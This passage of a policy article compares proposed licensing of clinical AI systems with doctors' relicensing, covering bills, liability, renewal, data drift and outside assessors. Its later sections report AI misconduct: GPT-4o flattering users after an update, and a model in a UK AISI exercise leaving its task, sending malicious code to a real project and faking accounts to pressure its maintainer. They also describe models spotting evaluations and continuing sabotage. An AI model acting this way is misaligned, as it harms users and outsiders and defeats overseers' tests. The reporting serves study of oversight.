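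Bergman's group wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developers' fees. The office's certification would bind the states, but they would still control matters such as supervision and enforcement. Bergman argues that Congress must pass a statute because the president cannot override state law through an executive order alone.

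The Cicero Institute would leave licensing to the states. The head of the state's professional licensing division would make the decisions, advised by a nine-member board that the governor appoints and can dismiss at any time. Four members would be health professionals, one would represent the public, and four would have expertise in fields such as AI, patient safety or health administration.

The board could not issue licences, but it could block new restrictions. Any general rule or benchmark that materially restricted what licensed AI may do, or created a material new barrier to entering the market, would need six of the nine votes. The four members from AI and related fields could therefore block such a rule alone. So could the four health professionals, but this power is much more useful to people who want fewer rules. The official would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk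 to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

The official would work to tight deadlines:

- Within 30 days of receiving an application, the official must tell the company whether anything is missing.
- Within 90 days of a complete application, the official must grant or refuse the licence. An ethics review can add 30 days.
- If the official misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence automatically once it swears that it has met the minimum requirements. This lasts 90 days or until the official decides, whichever comes first.

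Companies reasonably want to avoid waiting years for an answer. But an understaffed regulator would end up admitting AI systems based on the company's own claims, and an automated service can serve many patients in 90 days.

According to Bihorac, lawmakers introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* had the same deadlines and two-thirds rule, but gave the board the power to grant and revoke licences, whereas the August text gives that power to the state official.

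An editorial in JAMA Internal Medicine questioned whether regulators have the expertise to license AI, and asked who would be responsible when a licensed system caused harm. The doubt about expertise is particularly serious for the Cicero Institute's bill, because every state that adopted it would need people who could judge a clinical AI system within three months. A single federal office would have a better chance of hiring them.

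Bressman's group would make the supervising clinician and the hospital liable where the licence is restricted or the task is high-risk. Developers would become liable as their systems gained more independence. This rule is sensible when there is one developer, but Bressman's own case for licensing starts with products that several companies built together. Courts or contracts would still have to determine which company pays.

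The AMA's liability brief, also published in October, would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for the design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The Cicero Institute's bill would make the company liable but, except in cases such as gross negligence, would cap damages for harms such as pain and suffering during the provisional period, when regulators know least about the system.

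### Getting a licence in the first place

Bergman's plan has the most specific entry test. The AI must match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, the national exam for new doctors, and on any relevant specialty exam. It then enters supervised deployment, where clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately with a set number of patients.

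The supervised stage probably matters more than the exam. Language models do well on medical exam questions, so the exam may exclude few of the systems a serious company would submit. Supervised work can show whether the AI notices when a patient has left something out, and whether it hands over cases it should not handle.

Bressman's group proposes a similar two-part design. An AI system would pass technical tests for each skill and then complete a kind of residency at nationally accredited centres.

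The Cicero Institute would have the state official set the benchmarks. A newly licensed company would normally hold a provisional licence for at least two years, though it could apply for a full licence sooner. For that, it would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same field. This resembles the standard courts use to decide whether a doctor was negligent, so it could be easier to meet than a requirement to match the median doctor.

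During the provisional period, the official may limit the number of patients or require doctors to review early cases, but does not have to. The patient limits have a large exception. With a physician's referral or attestation, the company could treat anyone who consents and meets one of several criteria, such as having multiple chronic conditions or living in an area with too few health workers. That could improve access for people who badly need care, but it would also expose some of the sickest patients to a system before the state knew whether it worked.

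The bill sets a minimum of two years but no maximum. It has no specific rule for an AI system that still falls short of the human benchmark after two years, so a provisional licence could apparently continue indefinitely.

### Renewal, and what happens to a system that fails

Bressman's group proposes rerunning the benchmarks every year and updating them as standards change, so a system could pass one year and fail the next without getting any worse. The licensing board would also review data on each system's clinical performance, which might reveal problems that the benchmarks missed.

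In the proposal's comparison with doctors, the yearly rerun corresponds to maintenance of certification. But an AI system that did badly could lose its licence, which makes the proposal closer to UK revalidation and stricter than American states' requirements for doctors.

Under Bergman's plan, the licence would last one or two years, with monitoring in between. Because it would expire, the developer would have the burden of showing that the system still deserved a licence. In his interview, Bergman did not explain what would happen to patients if the system failed. That is a difficult question for a clinic with no doctors, because a regulator may hesitate to withdraw the only care available.

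The Cicero Institute's bill sets no expiry date for a full licence. It lets the official charge renewal fees and write renewal rules, but does not require a fresh evaluation. If the official tried to require one, companies could argue that it was a new barrier to entry and so needed six votes on the board.

Companies with full licences would still have to file yearly reports showing that their AI met the original benchmarks. The official could suspend a licence for performance drift, a fall in accuracy as patients, data or surroundings change. This is a real safeguard, but the company would prepare the report. The bill also presumes that AI health services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific safety risk, supported by data. Relicensing reverses that presumption, so permission ends unless the developer shows that the system is still good enough.

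The bill does include a useful requirement that every company arrange in advance how it would close down if it went bankrupt or lost its licence, including how it would transfer patients' records within 72 hours. Bressman's group proposes a wider choice of penalties. A board could put a system on probation or require a software fix before considering revocation. The group also proposes a public database of disciplined models, which would help a hospital in one state learn about a failure in another.

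A fixed renewal date can miss changes that happen soon after a test. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, propose conditional authorisation that institutions can renew, restrict, suspend or withdraw. A review would follow any material change, such as a new model, supplier or patient population. Rising complaints, or clinicians repeatedly overruling the system, could also prompt one. Someone outside the team using the AI must be able to trigger a review, because the team may not want to find a problem. These reviews would work well alongside a renewal date, which would catch gradual changes that nobody had reported.

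### What the law already does

Utah has allowed AI prescribing in time-limited pilots, including one for automated refills. Their end dates are useful because they force somebody to decide whether each pilot should continue. But a pilot for one company's product does not create a standard that other companies must meet. The state's medical board has objected to AI prescribing in these pilots. Bressman told Penn LDI that states experimenting with licences should set clear standards themselves rather than let developers dictate the terms.

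Article 44 of the European Union's AI Act limits certificates to five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to four years for systems on a separate list of high-risk uses. Developers can extend a certificate only after a reassessment. The independent bodies that issue certificates can also suspend or withdraw them if a system no longer meets the requirements.

Most systems on the high-risk list do not need a certificate, because their developers may assess them internally. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception. Medical AI needs a certificate when the device rules already require an outside body to check the product, as they do for most diagnostic software. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products.

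American device clearances have no expiry date. Developers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates that sets out what they will change and how they will test it. They can then make those changes without applying again. This suits software that changes often, but it does not require the developer to show every few years that the whole product still works.

The evidence behind the original clearance can also be thin. Liu and Liu cite a review of 903 AI devices, only 505 of which had a reported clinical performance study, though some developers may have done research that they did not report. Of the reported studies, 41 followed patients forward in time and 12 were randomised. Even so, the Cicero Institute's bill would make any company with FDA clearance for a particular use automatically eligible for a state licence for that use.

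Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits will apply to developers well beyond medicine, but they will assess the company, not renew a licence for any particular AI system.

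## Where does the comparison between a doctor and an AI system hold, and where does it fail?

Regulators grant a licence on the assumption that the holder will keep performing about as well as at the last check. That assumption becomes less reliable over time for both doctors and AI systems, which is the best reason to compare them. But an AI system can change much faster than a doctor, treat far more patients, and sometimes recognise that it is being tested.

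### How fast each can change

A five-year cycle is tolerable for doctors because most of them change slowly, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

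ChatGPT had no medical licence, but the case is useful because OpenAI published the dates and its own account of what went wrong. A yearly exam would almost certainly have missed a fault that lasted less than a week.

An alternative is to review a system after every material change, meaning one large enough to put earlier test results in doubt. Such a review would have helped here only if the reviewers had tested for the right thing or listened to testers who had doubts. OpenAI did review this update before launch, and the update passed. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour had a section against it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune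 (2025).

Material changes are also hard to identify. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI expected the overall effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. If developers decide what counts as material, they will probably classify some changes like this one as immaterial.

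Reviewing every update would delay releases. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If a regulator took 90 days to review each one, the limit in the Cicero Institute's bill, five consecutive reviews would take 450 days. Repairs are also updates, so a regulator would have to let developers restore an approved version immediately and review the change afterward.

Monitoring after launch caught the fault, and OpenAI could end it quickly because it had an earlier version to restore.

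Doctors can also change overnight. A surgeon can have a stroke or start drinking again, and the hospital isn't expected to wait for the next revalidation date to respond. Medicine already combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events, so the speed at which an AI system can change does not defeat the comparison. Relicensing AI would have to rely much more on the triggered reviews.

### Software that nobody has changed

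A model's accuracy depends on its patients and surroundings as well as its version, so a regulator that replaced scheduled reviews with reviews of new versions would miss some of the risk.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which Bergman cites in his case for licensing, shows how much a vendor's figures can differ from a hospital's own. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They measured how well it separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

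Epic has since revised the model, so those figures are out of date. They also show a poor fit with one hospital rather than performance drift, since nothing in the study suggests that the model once worked well in Michigan and then got worse. A local test before doctors relied on it would have exposed the problem. Bergman told Penn LDI that the new federal review of powerful models has the wrong focus because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", where people use the AI.

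An AI model can become less reliable while its code stays the same, because the data it receives can change. Vallijah Subasri and colleagues studied this drift in a model that predicted deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020 (JAMA Network Open, 2025). Changes in the mix of patients, the source of admissions or the laboratory tests shifted the data in ways that could harm the model's predictions. Retraining the model when monitoring detected a shift improved its predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study used old records, so it does not show that such monitoring helps patients.

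Liu and Liu would have changes in data sources and workflow trigger a review. That is sensible, but somebody has to notice the changes. A laboratory manager who buys a new blood analyser may not know that an AI system elsewhere in the hospital depends on the old one. A review on a fixed date could catch the mismatch.

The same reasoning applies to the American internists who kept their lifetime certificates. Their knowledge might be the same as it was in 1989, but medicine has changed since then. The comparison between doctors and AI holds up very well on this point.

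### How many cases it takes to see harm

AI has one large advantage over doctors, which is that it can produce enough cases to measure rare harms. Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. Suppose that a doctor or an AI system normally harms 1 patient in 1,000, and the rate doubles to 2 in 1,000. A regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The approximate number of cases needed is:

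n = [1.645√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁))]² / (p₁−p₀)²

Here p₀ is the normal rate, 0.001, and p₁ is the doubled rate, 0.002. The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 8,000 cases. Among these, the regulator would expect 8 harmed patients at the normal rate and 16 at the doubled rate. With counts this small, the formula's figure is slightly low, and an exact calculation gives roughly 1,000 more cases.

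| Harm doubles from | Cases needed | At 4,000 cases a year | At 4,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 per 1,000 | About 8,000 | 2 years | 2 days |
| 1 to 2 per 10,000 | About 80,000 | 20 years | 20 days |

A busy doctor might see 4,000 patients a year, so measuring how often they cause the rarer harm would take about half a career. This is a good reason for revalidation to rely on appraisals, feedback and complaints instead of each doctor's death rate. The same reason does not apply to an AI system that sees 4,000 patients a day.

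But the two-day figure generously assumes that staff recognise and record every harm. A missed cancer may not come to light for a year, and if nobody follows up the patients, it may never appear in the data. At the doubled rate, the AI in the example harms four extra patients every day. If each harm takes a month to surface, the AI will have harmed about 120 extra patients before the first case appears in the records. If nobody checks until a yearly renewal, the number could reach 1,460.

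The formula also assumes that harms are independent. Errors by one model often aren't, because the same mistake can recur in every patient with the same unusual blood result. The regulator then learns less from 8,000 cases than the formula implies. Repeating the test every two days at the 5% level would also produce about nine false alarms a year even if nothing were wrong. A regulator would therefore need a stricter threshold and more data.

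Pooling cases can also hide a local failure like the one in Michigan. If 4,000 daily cases come equally from 100 hospitals, each hospital contributes 40 a day and needs 200 days to collect 8,000. A small clinic would take about as long as a doctor to collect that many.

### Who supplies the evidence

Doctors assemble much of the evidence for their own revalidation, and they naturally pick work that shows them in a good light. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) drew on research into certification in other industries and recommended independent assessors who gather their own evidence. UK revalidation only partly meets that standard, because it also uses the employer's own records.

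AI has made doctors' portfolios harder to trust. In *Passing is not entrusting*, Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) note that examiners struggle to tell a candidate's own reflections from AI-written text. They also warn that a model may pass a medical exam partly because its training included similar questions. Examiners can deal with that by writing new questions and keeping them secret, as they do for human candidates.

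Even an accurate exam score may not predict the quality of care when doctors and AI work together. Nica and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outperformed both the doctors with access and those without. A regulator who tested only the model would have expected it to help doctors more than it did.

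Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

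In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. On a renewal exam this would look like a large improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models behave better or recognise tests better, and Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

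Awareness of being tested can also make a model appear more dangerous than it would be in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of all runs its reasoning correctly identified the tool results as fabricated. It might be more careful with a target it took to be real.

The best reply is that doctors also behave differently when somebody is watching, so medicine reviews their ordinary work as well as their exams. A hospital can likewise review an AI system's everyday records, and testers can make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. That reply is persuasive for now, but testers will have to keep improving their tests as models get better at spotting them.

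### Whether a test can reveal bad intent

Shipman would probably have passed a competence test, because such tests measure ability rather than intent. The Mythos 5 investigation found a similar gap between knowledge and conduct in a model.

The researchers replayed the original attack in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

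A written ethics exam would therefore have been badly misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's behaviour more likely came from reasoning biased towards finishing the task than from malice. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, even though many human programmers use such tools. A clinical system with the same bias might wrongly conclude that a warning in a patient's notes did not apply. This is speculation, since the experiments covered only cybersecurity, but a medical licensing exam would be unlikely to reveal such a bias.

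Tests of conduct can do better. In one set, UK AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases and its Opus 4.7 in none, though UK AISI advised caution because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Investigators also have powers over a model that no medical regulator has over a doctor. They can return it to the moment before a bad decision, change one fact and run it again 25 times. They can also read its written reasoning, although this may not accurately reflect how it reached the decision. The GMC had no such options with Shipman. Bad intent is hard to find in both doctors and models, but it may be easier to find in a model.

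### When every patient has the same doctor

A fault in a model reaches everyone who uses it, whereas a bad doctor harms only their own patients. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the sycophancy update. Second opinions are also less useful with AI, because two clinical products with different names may run on the same model, in which case they may well make the same mistake.

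Fixes spread as widely as faults. When a developer corrects a dosing error, every copy of the model can have the correction by the next morning, whereas nobody can retrain 400,000 doctors overnight. A shared model is therefore more dangerous than a doctor while a fault goes unnoticed, but easier to fix once someone finds it.

Suspension is harder to impose on an AI system than on a doctor. If the GMC suspends a GP, colleagues can usually take on the patients. If a regulator suspends a model that runs clinics in 40 towns, every clinic loses it on the same day. Developers can reduce the disruption by keeping an earlier approved version ready, as OpenAI did, but this doesn't help if that version has the same fault. A clinic with no doctors would also need an arrangement with human clinicians elsewhere.

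Downloaded weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to withdraw. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody could have rolled back an open model in the same way. Anyone who has the files can keep running the faulty version.

A licence could still do some good here. A surgeon struck off by the GMC still knows how to operate but loses the legal right to practise, and hospitals stop employing them. A regulator could likewise forbid clinics to use a particular version of a model, whoever holds the files. This would work reasonably well for hospitals, which answer to inspectors and insurers, but it would not protect a patient who runs the model on a laptop at home.

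### The responsible officer and the embedded assessor

A responsible officer knows how the doctor's workplace runs, but an officer who is short of surgeons also has a reason to keep the current ones. AI has had a rough equivalent since late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Dmytro Syzov reports for InternetUA (2026) that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. He adds that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

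OpenAI announced four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control. It may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another, Transluce, has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own tests, according to its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

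OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that they got less access than promised.

These assessors have some advantages over a responsible officer. They come from outside the company, can look for their own evidence instead of waiting for a portfolio, and can see earlier stages of a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model just before release miss dangers that arise while a company is building the model and using it internally.

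A responsible officer's report can lead the GMC to end a doctor's right to practise. AI companies, by contrast, invite their assessors, who can publish an alarming report, but no regulator has to act on it and no model loses a licence as a result.

They also work with the developer, so they may learn a lot about how a company trains and tests its models, but they are badly placed to notice that a system is missing cases of sepsis at one hospital.
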